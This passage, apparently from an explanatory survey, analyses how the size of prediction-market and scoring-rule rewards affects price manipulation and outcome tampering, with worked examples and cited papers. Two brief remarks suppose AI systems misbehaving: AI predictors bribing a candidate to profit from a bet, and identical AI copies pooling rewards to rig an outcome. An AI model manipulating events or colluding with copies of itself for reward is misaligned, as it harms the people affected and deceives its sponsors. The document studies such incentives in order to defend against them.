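
Traders who anticipate sabotage make it less profitable by lowering the price before the saboteur trades. If they think there is a 50% chance that somebody will force a delay, they price an otherwise 90% likely launch at 45%, and the saboteur's profit falls from $2,303 to $598. In an LMSR, suspicion that arises only after the saboteur has traded does not reduce the profit, because later trades do not change what the saboteur earns.

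### A lone forecaster gains from certainty

A single forecaster paid by a sponsor gains from tampering only if it makes the event more predictable. It has no earlier trader to bet against, so it can't profit by causing a surprise.

Under any proper scoring rule, as Boutilier sets out, an honest forecaster's expected score is a convex function of the event's probability. For the logarithmic payment in the launch example, the function is

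b [s ln s + (1−s) ln(1−s) + ln 2]

The forecaster's expected reward is zero when the event's probability is 50% and rises equally on either side, reaching 0.693b when the outcome is certain. A forecaster who moves the event's probability from 10% to 90% gains nothing, because the event is as predictable as before. One who moves it from 50% to certainty gains 0.693b.

A market trader receives the same score but also pays the score of the previous forecast. When the trader turns a 10% event into a 90% event, the previous forecast becomes badly wrong, so the trader pays less, and this reduction accounts for the whole 1.758b.

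The table compares the two incentives by the gain each offers over an honest forecast at the original probability, before subtracting the cost of acting. The market price is assumed to start at that probability.

| Change in the chance of shipping on time | Lone forecaster's gain | Market trader's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 90% | 0 | 1.758b |
| 50% to 100% | 0.693b | 0.693b |
| 70% to 100% | 0.611b | 0.357b |
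| 70% to 0% | 0.611b | 1.204b |
| 90% to 50% | −0.368b | 0.511b |
| 90% to 0% | 0.325b | 2.303b |

When the chance of success is 70%, the lone forecaster earns the same bonus, 0.611b, for guaranteeing success as for guaranteeing failure, so it prefers whichever is cheaper to arrange. The forecaster could expect to gain the same amount by visiting the factory and learning the answer. A stake large enough to justify spending $600 on research is therefore large enough to justify spending $600 on sabotage. The same preference for certainty applies when a forecast changes the event because people read it, and influencing the event this way costs the forecaster nothing.

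Competition between forecasters can bring back the reward for surprise. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, a reader considers AI predictors that try to be more accurate than one another. If the others all expect one candidate to win the presidency, a predictor could bribe that candidate to drop out and then bet on the rival. The reply was that predictors able to act would indeed have this incentive, but that by default a predictive model's only action is to make predictions.

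### Employees who help or sabotage a project

Several people can often influence an event, and they may bet on opposite sides. *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) models employees who trade on whether a project will meet its deadline and can each help or hinder it. Some start out more optimistic than others, and each has private information, which the market price reveals to everyone.

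An employee's effort changes the log-odds of success, which is ln(p/(1−p)) for a probability p. Positive effort helps the project and negative effort harms it. More effort costs progressively more, and helping costs the same as harming. Employees who hold contracts on success choose to help, and those who have bet on failure choose sabotage. The condition for the best level of effort simplifies to

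marginal cost of effort = (own belief − market price) / risk aversion

Risk aversion here measures how strongly an employee dislikes uncertain income, and its inverse is an amount of money. An employee who agrees with the market price places no bet and makes no effort. The further the employee's belief is from the price, the larger the bet and the greater the effort.

Suppose two employees each have an inverse risk aversion of $1,000. One gives the project a 50% chance of success, and the other gives it 10%. In the model, the market price is then 25%, halfway between the two beliefs in log-odds. The optimist holds about 1,100 contracts on success, and the pessimist holds the opposite position. The optimist adds effort until the marginal cost reaches $250, which is $1,000 × (0.50 − 0.25). The pessimist stops when the marginal cost reaches $150.

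If the marginal cost rises by $1,000 for each unit of log-odds, the optimist adds 0.25 and the pessimist subtracts 0.15. The net gain of 0.10 raises the market price from about 23% to 25%. The two spend $42.50 in total, though the optimist alone could have produced the same change for $5. Ottaviani and Sørensen call the offsetting part of such efforts socially wasted.

The optimist works harder because effort changes a probability most when it is near 50%. Adding 0.1 to the log-odds raises a 50% chance by about 2.5 percentage points but a 10% chance by about 0.9. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that, for two traders with equal risk aversion, the efforts cancel only when the price is 50%. The net effect helps the project when the price is below 50% and harms it when the price is above 50%. Tampering therefore pulls the probability towards 50%, but not past it, and makes the event less predictable.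 A lone forecaster, by contrast, has an incentive to make the event more predictable.

The prediction that efforts largely offset each other depends on sabotage being as difficult as help. Where sabotage is easier, the pessimists have an advantage and the net effect is more likely to be harmful.

This model has no sponsor or liquidity parameter, and the employees choose how much to bet. If each contract paid out $10 instead of $1, it would make no difference, because they would buy a tenth as many contracts and carry the same risk. Their willingness to bear risk determines the stake. An employee with half the risk aversion bets twice as much at the same belief and price, and keeps adding effort until its marginal cost is twice as high.

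Ottaviani and Sørensen assume that employees ignore the effect of their trades on the price, which they describe as perhaps unrealistic. They also assume that risk aversion does not vary with wealth, which makes the price a meaningful probability that takes the tampering into account. Without this second assumption, they expect the price to be biased in general. They leave open whether a firm gains or loses overall by opening such a market.

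### When tampering costs nothing

A smaller stake discourages tampering only if tampering has a cost. In *Trading On A Rigged Game*, Chakraborty and Das study a game in which tampering costs nothing. Two players, Alice and Bob, trade on the result of a vote and then cast the only two votes. The game is modelled on experiments in which students traded on the ratings that they and their classmates would give their course instructors.

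Alice and Bob each have a private opinion, up or down. The market opens at 50%, and its contract pays $1 if both vote up, 50 cents if they split and nothing if both vote down. Alice trades first. Bob may trade after her, and Alice knows the probability that he will. Both then vote at the same time. If Bob has not traded, he votes according to his opinion. Once a player has traded, they vote whichever way makes them the most money.

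Once Alice has raised the price, she profits from a higher result, so Bob can infer that she will vote up. If Bob trades, he can either vote up as well and raise the price to 100%, or vote down and move the price to 50%, the value that a split vote will produce. If Alice has set the price at r, the first option earns Bob b ln(1/r) and the second earns b × KL(0.5‖r). The two are equal when r is 80%, so Bob does better by agreeing with Alice below that price and by voting against her above it.

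Suppose Alice raises the price to 90%. Bob would earn 0.105b by voting up and 0.511b by voting down, so he votes down and Alice loses 0.511b. If she stops at 80%, Bob votes up. Alice then makes 0.470b, or 68% of the total profit, and Bob makes 0.223b. At b = $1,000, Alice takes $470 from the sponsor and Bob takes $223. Under a quadratic scoring rule, the highest price at which Bob still votes up is 75%, and Alice's share of the profit rises to 75%.

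When Bob is likely to trade, this collusion is an equilibrium. Alice moves the price to 80% or 20%, whichever matches the honest vote Bob is more likely to cast, in case he does not trade. If he does trade, he votes with her and the closing price is a perfect forecast. But the result need not reflect either player's real opinion, so the sponsor learns nothing about the instructor from an accurate price.

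When Bob is unlikely to trade, Alice does better by predicting his honest vote. She sets the price at the average vote she expects, including her own. If her opinion is informative about Bob's, observers can work out her opinion from this price, even when she votes against her own opinion. If Bob does trade, he moves the price to the result that his vote and hers will produce.

The price becomes informative only when Bob is very unlikely to trade. Suppose each player has a 90% chance of judging the instructor correctly, so Alice thinks there is an 82% chance that Bob shares her opinion. In an LMSR market, they collude unless the chance of Bob trading is below about 4%. If their judgments are only 60% reliable, the threshold is about 17%.

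Neither threshold depends on b. Because voting is free, halving the stake halves the profit from every combination of trades and votes, so the players would make the same choices for $1 as for $1,000.

The stake matters if voting dishonestly harms the voter even slightly. Suppose Bob honestly favours a down vote and Alice has raised the price. The most he can gain by voting up instead of down is 0.693b, when Alice leaves the price close to 50%. He votes honestly if the embarrassment or lost reputation from voting against his opinion would be worse for him than losing that amount. At b = $10, harm equivalent to losing $7 is enough to keep him honest, but at b = $1,000 it would have to be equivalent to losing about $693.

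Traders may also bet between Alice's turn and Bob's. Chakraborty (2017), in *On the Aggregation of Subjective Inputs from Multiple Sources*, simulated ten such traders. When Alice and Bob both followed their strategies from the two-player game, each earned at least as much on average as when one or both were truthful. The simulations did not test every strategy, so they do not show that this behaviour is an equilibrium with more traders.

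The same conflict arises when traders vote on how to settle a market. Chakraborty and Das give the example of Augur, a decentralised platform where "reporters" vote on outcomes and can also bet on them. A reporter can change the official result without influencing the event itself. *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets* (Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock, 2016) proposes paying such voters and derives conditions under which the payments make truthful voting worthwhile, even for voters with positions in the market.

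### When some actions cost more than others

Employees' actions normally affect their pay, workload and reputation. *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) shows that these effects can make a market harmless. In the paper's model, Alice and Bob work on a project for two weeks. Each week they choose high or low effort and trade on whether the project will succeed. The chance of success is the proportion of high effort over the two weeks, weighted by each person's influence.

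If the employer pays enough to make effort a net reward, both employees work hard and report their beliefs honestly. If effort is a large enough net burden, both make little effort but still report honestly. In both cases, the market doesn't change how hard they work. When high and low effort are equally attractive, employees may misreport their beliefs and do not always work hard.

Bob's decision in the second week shows why the costs dominate. Suppose he has three-quarters of the influence and Alice has one-quarter. His effort that week can change the chance of success by 37.5 percentage points. In the model, Alice assumes that he is equally likely to choose high or low effort, so either choice puts the chance of success 18.75 points away from her estimate. Under the quadratic scoring rule that Di and colleagues use, correcting a price by this much earns about 0.07 units of score. Bob can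 earn up to that amount whether he works or not, so his choice depends on the direct cost or reward of effort.

When effort is costly, the proof applies only if the cost exceeds half the square of the larger share of influence. For a three-quarters share, that is about 0.28 units a week. These are units of a score whose size is fixed, so the required cost in money rises with the stake. Effort must cost more than about $281 a week if one unit is worth $1,000, and more than about $28,100 if one unit is worth $100,000. A cost that keeps behaviour unchanged at a small stake may therefore be too low at a large one.

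Di and colleagues extend the case of rewarded effort to four weeks and reach the same conclusion. They acknowledge that their model includes only two employees, both indifferent to risk, and that effort is either a net cost to both or a net reward to both. Each employee also assumes that the other thinks only about the current week. Di and colleagues recommend experiments to test whether costly actions restore honest reporting in practice.

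### Scoring rules that never reward harmful acts

A sponsor can also add a reward for the outcome it wants. In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) identify every proper scoring rule under which no forecaster can gain from an action that harms the sponsor. They call these rules principal-aligned, where the principal is the sponsor.

Suppose the launch market stands at 90% with b = $1,000, and an engineer agrees with this price. The engineer expects no profit from honest trading but could make $2,303 by betting on a delay and causing it. The firm could promise the engineer a bonus if the product ships on time. Without interference, the engineer has a 90% chance of receiving the bonus, and so prefers not to interfere if the bonus is more than $2,558. The bonus does not depend on the engineer's forecast, so it does not change the incentive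 to report honestly.

An engineer who privately believes that the chance is only 50% needs a larger bonus, because they are less likely to receive it. They would need about $3,580 to give up sabotage, even after allowing for the $511 they expect from trading honestly. The required bonus also increases in proportion to b.

The cost also grows with the number of people involved because bonuses, unlike LMSR payments, do not cancel from one trader to the next. Any one engineer might be able to delay the launch alone, so each needs a bonus larger than their own possible profit from sabotage. If ten engineers each need a $2,558 bonus, the firm would pay $25,580 if the product ships on time, compared with at most $693 for an ordinary market that opens at 50%.

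Shi and colleagues prove that this problem is general. With n agents, a sponsor using any mechanism that never rewards harmful acts must, in the worst case, pay on the order of n times as much as with a mechanism that lacks this protection. They find a similar result when the sponsor's preferences are uncertain or the agents can take only some actions.

As Boutilier observes, their model leaves out anything the forecasters gain or lose apart from the payment. Real employees may already have a share in the project's success, or may lose their jobs if caught sabotaging it. These incentives can partly replace the bonus, so a firm may be able to pay less than the worst case suggests.

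A public exchange cannot easily pay bonuses to everyone who might influence an event, and may not know who they are. Macey and Enriques (2026) argue in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* that prediction markets should instead exclude contracts that give participants an incentive to influence the outcome, while protecting informed trading.

### Contracts that settle on a market price

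Many contracts pay according to the price of an asset, such as a commodity or a share, and a contract holder can move that price by trading the asset. Economists studied this problem in futures markets, where many contracts settle in cash instead of by delivery of the asset.

Suppose a trader holds 1,000 contracts, each of which pays the price of an asset at noon. Each unit of the asset the trader buys before noon raises the price by one cent, and the price returns to its original level after noon. Buying 1,000 units raises the noon price by $10, which adds $10,000 to the contracts' payout. The trader pays an average of $5 per unit above the original price, and so loses $5,000 when selling the units after noon. The net profit is $5,000.

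If each unit of the asset bought raises its price by λ and the trader holds N contracts, the trader maximizes profit by buying N units, for a profit of λN²/2. Doubling the number of contracts quadruples the profit, while doubling the depth of the asset market halves it. The relevant stake is the size of the contract position relative to the depth of the market that determines settlement. A contract that pays a fixed sum if the price is above a certain level, like Polymarket's short-term Bitcoin contracts, can be easier to exploit, because a very small price change may decide the entire payout.

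This calculation takes the contract position as given. *Futures Manipulation with "Cash Settlement"* (Kumar and Seppi, 1992) also models how a manipulator acquires the position. The manipulator has no information about the asset's value, but other traders cannot tell its futures orders from ordinary ones. It can therefore build a position without the price fully adjusting, then trade the asset before settlement and profit on average. As more manipulators compete, their profits fall towards zero, though their trading can still affect the market's liquidity.

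*Competition and Manipulation in Derivative Contract Markets* (Zhang, 2022) studies how competition in the underlying market affects this kind of distortion. If many other traders are ready to sell the asset when its price rises, a contract holder has to buy more of it to raise the price by the same amount.

A sponsor can also change how it calculates the settlement price. *Robust Benchmark Design* (Duffie and Dworczak, 2021) models an administrator who estimates an asset's value from transactions by traders who may profit from distorting the estimate. In this model, the best formula gives little weight to small transactions and nearly equal weight to all large ones. A small trade at an artificial price costs the manipulator little, so giving it little weight forces the manipulator to risk more money to move the estimate.

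## When a stake can be both large enough and small enough

Raising the stake makes price manipulation more expensive but outcome tampering more profitable. A sponsor therefore needs a stake large enough to deter manipulation but too small to make tampering worthwhile. Such a stake exists only if changing the outcome costs enough relative to what a manipulator would gain from a distorted forecast.

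### The workable range

Suppose the launch market stands at 50%, which is the true probability of shipping on time. A project manager would gain V if the forecast rose to 80%. An engineer could make the outcome certain at a cost of c. Under the LMSR, the manager expects to lose b × KL(p‖r) by pushing the price from p to r, while the engineer expects to earn b × KL(s‖p) by changing the probability from p to s and betting on the change. Neither of them profits if

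V/KL(p‖r) < b < c/KL(s‖p)

A stake works if it is between these limits. If the manager would gain V = $500 and fixing the outcome would cost c = $5,000, b must be more than $500/0.2231, or about $2,241, and less than $5,000/0.6931, or about $7,213. If the manager would gain $2,000 instead, the lower limit rises to about $8,963, which is above the upper limit, so no stake works. In this example, a workable stake exists only if fixing the outcome costs more than about 3.1 times what the manager would gain.

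In a new two-outcome market that opens at 50%, the sponsor can lose at most b ln 2. Someone who can guarantee the outcome earns that same amount by trading before anyone else, so the sponsor should keep the maximum subsidy below the cost of fixing the event. Once honest traders have moved the price, a tamperer can win their money too, and the safe subsidy may be smaller.

The two limits assume that the manipulator and the tamperer are different people. A manager who can do both could pay $5,000 to guarantee an on-time launch, profit from the shares and also collect the $500. The $500 covers part of the cost of tampering, so the upper limit falls to $4,500/0.6931, or about $6,492. Other traders can widen the range by correcting the price. If the manager has to restore the manipulated price after each of three corrections, the expected loss is four times as large, and the lower limit drops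 to about $560.

The range also moves as the event becomes more or less likely. The table keeps V at $500 and assumes that $5,000 can guarantee either outcome.

| True probability and market price | Smallest b that deters pushing the price to 80% | Largest b that deters tampering |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $858 | $4,153 |
| 50% | $2,241 | $7,213 |
| 60% | $4,778 | $5,457 |
| 70% | $17,751 | $4,153 |

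At 70%, no value of b is both large enough and small enough. Exaggerating costs the manager little because only ten points are left, and a saboteur earns more by causing a delay that traders consider unlikely. A sponsor who sets b at $5,000 in January could find by February that good news has made it too small to deter the manager and too large to deter the saboteur. However, a ten-point exaggeration may do less harm than a thirty-point one, so a sponsor might accept it and concentrate on preventing tampering.

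The inequality is a calculation from the LMSR formula, not a published theorem. Tetlock and Hahn calculate the best subsidy when a trader has an outside interest, but they assume no one can influence the outcome, so their model has no tampering limit.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives an upper limit on accuracy payments in a related setting, where a sponsor asks what would happen under each available action and then chooses one. A forecaster paid only for accuracy might recommend the most predictable action instead of the best one. The paper proposes paying the forecaster according to how well the chosen action turns out, plus a smaller amount for accuracy. Suppose the forecaster receives 1% of the firm's profit, and the best launch plan would earn at least $100,000 more than any other. An accuracy payment of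 less than $1,000 then cannot make a worse plan more attractive to the forecaster. To set this limit, the sponsor needs at least a rough estimate of the profit gap between the plans.

### The stake that research requires

The stake must also be large enough to pay for research. A signal is worth b times its mutual information with the outcome. This mutual information is the average KL divergence between the trader's belief after seeing the signal and their belief before it.

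Suppose a survey of the firm's suppliers costs $50 and moves a trader's belief from 50% to either 60% or 40%, with equal probability. KL(0.6‖0.5) is 0.0201, so b must be at least $50/0.0201, or about $2,483. This is higher than the $2,241 needed to deter the manager, so it becomes the lower end of the range.

At that stake, guaranteeing the outcome earns $1,721, so the firm can safely pay for this $50 survey only if tampering costs more than 34 times as much. A smaller stake is enough when the evidence is stronger. If a $50 test settled the question one time in five and otherwise revealed nothing, b would only have to be about $361. Either the survey or the test would let a trader name the right outcome 60% of the time, but the logarithmic score gives a much larger expected reward for being certain occasionally than for having a slight hint every time.

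*The Market Is the Reward* (2026), a study of how to design markets shared by humans and AI systems, reports simulations in which liquidity and information also depend on each other. Making liquidity ideal raised the markets' performance score by 0.37 when it was the first improvement but did not raise it when it was the last. Better information added 0.09 when it came first and 0.33 when it came last. Traders can hardly use better information until they can trade on it at an acceptable cost.

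A sponsor can provide this liquidity without running the market. Tetlock and Hahn prove that, in their model, a decision maker can achieve the same result by placing random orders with a competitive market maker. These orders make it harder for the market maker to recognise informed trades, which lets informed traders profit. The sponsor knows the size of its own orders and can subtract their effect from the price. It can also keep that information private, so other people see a less accurate forecast.

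### Buying more research with a capped payment

The logarithmic score is only one way to reward research. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2022) looks for the proper scoring rule that gives a forecaster the most reason to do research when every payment must lie between zero and a fixed cap.

For a yes-or-no question that starts at 50%, the best rule amounts to asking the forecaster which outcome is more likely and paying the full cap if that outcome happens, or nothing otherwise. With a cap of $500, a forecaster who has done no research expects to receive $250. The supplier survey raises their chance of being right to 60% and their expected payment to $300, and the $50 increase just covers the survey's cost.

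If the starting probability is 80%, the forecaster can instead choose between a bet that pays $125 if the event happens and one that pays $500 if it does not. Each bet is worth an average of $100 without research, so any evidence helps the forecaster choose between them. The sponsor needs to know only the starting probability to set up these bets, not how informative the research will be.

The quadratic rule is a much less efficient way to pay for weak evidence. With payments between zero and the cap, the supplier survey raises the expected quadratic score by only 1% of the cap, compared with 10% under the two-bet rule, so the firm would need a cap of $5,000 instead of $500. Much of the quadratic rule's payment range is used to distinguish between confident forecasts that the survey would never justify. Li and colleagues show that a sponsor who does not know the starting probability cannot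 do much better in the worst case, where the quadratic rule is within a factor of 32 of the best possible rule.

However, a rule that is good at encouraging research may do little to prevent manipulation. The table compares three rules for a question that starts at 50%, with the reward under each set just large enough for the $50 survey to pay for itself.

| Rule | Size | Expected cost of reporting 80% when the belief is 50% | Gain from guaranteeing the outcome |
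|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | b = $2,483 | $554 | $1,721 |
| Quadratic | $5,000 cap | $450 | $1,250 |
| Two bets | $500 cap | $0 | $250 |

The two-bet rule greatly reduces the reward for tampering, so it suits an event that somebody could easily change. But a forecaster loses nothing under it by exaggerating from 50% to 80%, and the sponsor learns only which outcome the forecaster considers more likely. Li and colleagues point out that mixing in a very small amount of a stricter rule gives the forecaster a reason to report an exact belief, though an outside interest of even a few dollars could outweigh it. Of the three rules, only the logarithmic rule deters a manager with $500 to gain.

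A sponsor with many questions can also get more research from a fixed cap by linking the rewards. Li and colleagues consider research on n questions, where the work on each has a 1/n chance of revealing its answer. If the sponsor averages the scores, the incentive to do the research shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. If the forecaster can instead do the research first and then choose which question to be scored on, the incentive does not shrink towards zero.

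*Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (2022) studies forecasters who choose which questions to research. For a single question, it finds that the smallest sufficient budget is twice the cost of research divided by the probability that the research succeeds. A $50 test with a one-in-five chance of success therefore needs a budget of $500.

All these calculations assume that forecasters do not mind risk. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, give an example in which a quadratic rule pays an analyst up to $100. An analyst who believes a project has a 75% chance of success, and reports that honestly, gets $93.75 if it succeeds and $43.75 if it fails, an average of $81.25. A report of 50% pays $75 either way, and a sufficiently cautious analyst will prefer it.

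Risk aversion also limits how much research a sponsor can buy. Liu and Saona analyse the two-bet rule when research raises the chance of being right from 50% to 75%. A risk-neutral forecaster would spend up to 25% of the prize on this research. The share rises slightly, to 26.3%, at moderate risk aversion, then falls towards zero as risk aversion increases. A larger prize affects the share in the same way as greater risk aversion. Their formula implies that a forecaster with a risk tolerance (the inverse of risk aversion) of $1,000 would spend at most $693 on this research, however large the prize.

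The same preferences have a strong effect in an LMSR market. A trader with a risk tolerance of $10,000 will pay for the $50 supplier survey only if b is at least about $3,300, rather than $2,483. If the trader's risk tolerance is below about $2,450, no value of b is large enough. A deeper market lets this trader place a larger bet, but they do not want to. The sponsor would have to find someone with more capital or pay for the survey directly.

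### When people can tamper a little

Tampering is often a matter of degree. For example, a manager can hire one extra contractor or ten. Each additional percentage point of probability usually costs more than the last. Suppose that moving the probability from p to s costs k(s−p)²/2. If k is $1,000,000, a one-point change costs $50 and a ten-point change costs $5,000.

A trader who agrees with the market price p can earn about b(s−p)²/(2p(1−p)) by making a small change in the event's probability, from p to s. The cost also grows with the square of the change, so small changes are unprofitable if b is below k p(1−p), which is $250,000 when the probability is 50%. Large changes can be profitable at a lower b because the reward grows faster than the cost as the outcome approaches certainty. Making a 50% event certain costs $125,000 and earns 0.693b, so it is profitable once b exceeds about $180,000.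 A sponsor should therefore keep b well below k p(1−p).

A trader who disagrees with the price holds shares, which gives them a reason to tamper. This is true at any stake, because the first small increase in the probability costs almost nothing. Let L be the difference in log-odds between the trader's belief and the market price. If b is well below k p(1−p), the trader changes the event's probability by about bL/k.

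Price manipulation moves in the opposite direction. A manipulator who gains v for each full unit of price distorts the forecast by about v p(1−p)/b. The sum of the change in the event and the error in the forecast is smallest near

b = √(v k p(1−p)/L)

Suppose the true probability is 60%, the market price is 50%, v is $1,000 and k is $1,000,000. Then L is 0.405, and the formula gives a stake of about $24,300. The table shows the exact results for this example.

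| b | Error in the forecast from manipulation | Change in the event from tampering |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 17.5 points | 0.04 points |
| $10,000 | 2.3 points | 0.4 points |
| $24,300 | 1.0 points | 1.1 points |
| $100,000 | 0.2 points | 7.1 points |

At $24,300, the stake is about a tenth of k p(1−p), and the approximation works well. If the stake is above about $123,000, the trader does better by paying $80,000 to make the event certain than by making small adjustments.

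The formula gives equal weight to a point of error in the forecast and a point of change in the event, but most sponsors would not. If a point of tampering does four times as much harm as a point of forecasting error, the best stake halves to about $12,200. Estimating k is harder than choosing these weights. Ottaviani and Sørensen, whose model also has tampering costs that rise with effort, leave both the measurement of tampering in corporate markets and possible remedies to future work.

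### What can eliminate the range

A sponsor rarely knows V or c accurately. In the original example, the upper limit on b is about 3.2 times the lower one, so fairly modest errors can mean that no stake satisfies both limits. If the manager might gain as much as $1,000 and tampering might cost as little as $2,500, b would have to be both above $4,481 and below $3,607. A stake in the middle of the estimated range gives some protection against these errors. At b = $4,020, the market still deters a manager who would gain up to about $897 and an engineer whose cost is at least $2,787.

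The relevant cost is the lowest at which anyone could tamper with the outcome, and it may fall as the deadline approaches. Delaying the launch might take months of sabotage in January, but on the last day of February it might only take withholding one signature. If withholding the signature costs an engineer the equivalent of $500 and the market stands at 90%, b must be below $217 to deter the engineer.

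*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* finds a similar effect for contracts that depend on an asset's price. Manipulation is most profitable when pushing the asset's price can still decide the contract, and more noise in the settlement price widens the range in which this is possible. Only part of what ordinary traders lose becomes the manipulator's profit. The rest covers the cost of pushing the asset's price or goes to the prediction market's market maker, so the traders' losses can be much larger than the manipulator's profit.

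One response is to reduce the stake as the contract nears its end. *The Market Is the Reward* suggests that a market for predicting a release date could spread a fixed subsidy over the life of the contract according to when evidence arrives. Ending trading early is simpler, but people who already hold shares would still profit from changing the outcome.

Bets in other markets also count towards the reward for tampering. If a public exchange offers a contract on the same launch and is as deep as an LMSR market with b = $10,000, someone who guarantees the outcome can earn about $6,931 there. That profit alone exceeds the $5,000 cost of tampering, so the firm cannot remove the incentive by shrinking its own market. The outside market does make price manipulation harder. If traders can buy in one market and sell in the other, the manager has to hold up both prices to keep either at 80%. The firm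 may then do better to use the exchange's price than to subsidise a second forecast.

Colluding forecasters can combine their rewards if the sponsor pays each of them separately. The firm must set b = $2,483 for each forecaster to make the supplier survey worthwhile. Three forecasters who agree to rig the outcome would then gain a total of $5,164, enough to cover the $5,000 cost. The firm can therefore safely pay no more than two people to do the same research. Identical copies of an AI system could pool their rewards in the same way. In an LMSR market, rewards don't multiply like this because each trader pays the previous trader's score, but colluding traders can still share the profit that one of them would have made alone.

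Some forecasts influence such large decisions that no reasonable subsidy could protect the forecasts from manipulation. Suppose a company would gain $50 million if a forecast rose from 50% to 80% and persuaded a government to approve a project. Deterring the company would require a b of about $224 million, which exposes the sponsor to a loss of up to $155 million. Rigging the event would also have to cost more than $155 million, or somebody could profit by rigging it. If publishing the forecast is enough to change the event, tampering costs nothing and the upper limit on the stake is zero.

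### Position limits, trade limits, penalties and exclusion

A sponsor can also keep the stake the same and change who may trade, how much they may trade, or what happens to them if they tamper.

A position limit caps one person's profit, however deep the market is. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that PredictIt limited each trader to $850 per contract, while the Iowa Electronic Markets limit a trader's total investment to $500. Someone who spends $850 on shares at 50 cents can make at most $850. If tampering costs $5,000, the sponsor can raise b without making tampering profitable for any one trader. The protection is weaker for unlikely outcomes, because $850 spent at 10 cents a share can earn up to $7,650. It also fails if people can trade through several accounts.

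Position limits restrict manipulators too, including the high-budget "whale" that *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* simulates. But they make corrections harder to fund. At b = $100,000, bringing the launch market from 80% back to 50% takes $47,000, which would have to come from at least 56 traders under an $850 limit. The price then depends more on how many people hold a view and less on what the best-informed traders know.

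Evidence from the 2024 US presidential election fits this concern. In the final month, PredictIt gave Donald Trump an average chance of 53%, compared with 57% to 60% on exchanges without such limits and 50% to 51% in models based on polls. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* attributes the difference to large traders whose positions did not follow their politics. They held most of the volume on Kalshi, but PredictIt's limit prevented anyone from trading at that size. Trump won, so the exchanges without limits scored best and the models scored worst. A single national result is weak evidence, though, because any forecast that leaned further towards Trump would have scored better.

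Huang and Shoham propose limiting how far a trader can move the price in one turn, which slows the market down. The number of rounds rises exponentially as the limit shrinks, although the most accurate limits often needed fewer than ten rounds. When the simulated market contained no manipulator, stopping early reduced accuracy only negligibly. If the limit is too small, an honest trader who moves the price as far as allowed may reveal nothing new, which gives the manipulator time to feed more false information into the price.

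Trade limits are much less effective against tampering. Someone who plans to delay the launch can build a position over several turns, and their profit depends on how much they hold in total. The limit helps only if other traders notice the buying and move the price before the position is complete.

Penalties raise the cost of tampering without weakening the reward for accuracy. If an engineer faces a 10% chance of a $50,000 fine, the expected cost of tampering rises from $5,000 to $10,000 and the largest safe stake doubles to about $14,400. A penalty that grows with the profit can remove the upper limit on the stake. Suppose an offender has the same 10% chance of being caught, and if caught forfeits the profit and pays a fine nine times as large. The expected penalty then equals the profit at every value of b. But at b = $100,000, someone who guaranteed a 50% event would make about $69,000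 and owe a fine of about $624,000, which is more than most employees could pay.

Hanson's blog post *Market Sabotage is Rare* argues that if traders have a similar ability to influence events, sabotage should be less common in prediction markets than in stock markets, where much more money is at stake. He expects a substantial risk only when an event is far easier to influence than a company's share price. He first recommends ensuring that courts can subpoena trading records when they suspect a crime. A reader objected that gambling platforms open to the general public may attract more impulsive people than the stock market does. A penalty that would stop a careful investor might not deter them.

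Penalties are harder to use against price manipulation. Withholding a signature leaves evidence, but a trader who bought shares at 80 cents can claim to have been optimistic. For a single forecaster, Boutilier's proposal to subtract the outside interest from the payment is a more direct remedy. If the firm can subtract all but $100 of the manager's $500 gain, the stake needed to prevent a report of 80% falls from $2,241 to $448. The firm would still need b = $2,483 to make the supplier survey worthwhile.

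Excluding people who can change the event has the largest effect when one of them can change it cheaply. If an engineer can delay the launch at a personal cost of $200, b must stay below $289, which is far too low to deter the manager or pay for the survey. Barring that engineer restores the original range if everyone else would have to spend at least $5,000. But the engineer may also know more about the launch than anyone in the market. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) gives the example of a congressional staffer, who may know more than the public about a coming vote and be able to influence it.

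The firm could keep some of this information by asking the engineer for a separate forecast at a small stake, such as b = $100, and publishing it to the traders. Guaranteeing the outcome of a 50% event would earn the engineer only $69, less than the $200 cost. This arrangement works if the engineer has no strong interest in whether the forecast is high or low and cannot bet through a friend. Without those conditions, the larger market would reward the engineer for misleading traders as well as for delaying the launch.

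## Forecasts that change events by being read: why scaling the reward does not help

A performative prediction is a forecast that changes the probability of an event because people read it and react. For example, if customers read that their bank is likely to suffer a run, they may withdraw their money and cause one. If the forecaster cares only about its score, a larger reward does not make such a forecast more honest, because multiplying every possible payment by the same positive number does not change which report is best for the forecaster.

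The classical theory of scoring rules does not cover forecasts that change events by being read. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* notes that McCarthy's 1956 paper assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client could influence the event.

### The same best report at every stake

Suppose the firm publishes its launch forecast and its parts suppliers read it. They prioritize products they expect to ship, so each percentage point added to the forecast adds half a point to the true probability. A forecast of 70% leaves the chance of shipping on time at 70%, while a forecast of 90% raises it to 80%. The forecaster knows this, can affect the launch only through its forecast, and earns the logarithmic score.

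| Published forecast | Resulting chance of shipping on time | Expected payment at b = $10 | Expected payment at b = $1,000 | Expected payment at b = $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | $0.40 | $40 | $4,041 |
| 70% | 70% | $0.82 | $82 | $8,228 |
| 80% | 75% | $1.23 | $123 | $12,343 |
| 90% | 80% | $1.48 | $148 | $14,834 |
| 95% | 82.5% | $1.27 | $127 | $12,658 |
| 99% | 84.5% | −$0.29 | −$29 | −$2,915 |

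Only the 70% forecast matches the probability it produces. But whatever the size of the reward, the forecaster does best by reporting about 90%, which is ten points higher than the resulting probability.

Let f(r) be the probability that results from a forecast of r. The expected payment is

b × [f(r) ln(r/0.5) + (1−f(r)) ln((1−r)/0.5)]

The expression in square brackets does not contain b, so the same r maximises it at any stake. At the best report,

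r − f(r) = f′(r) × r(1−r) × ln(r/(1−r))

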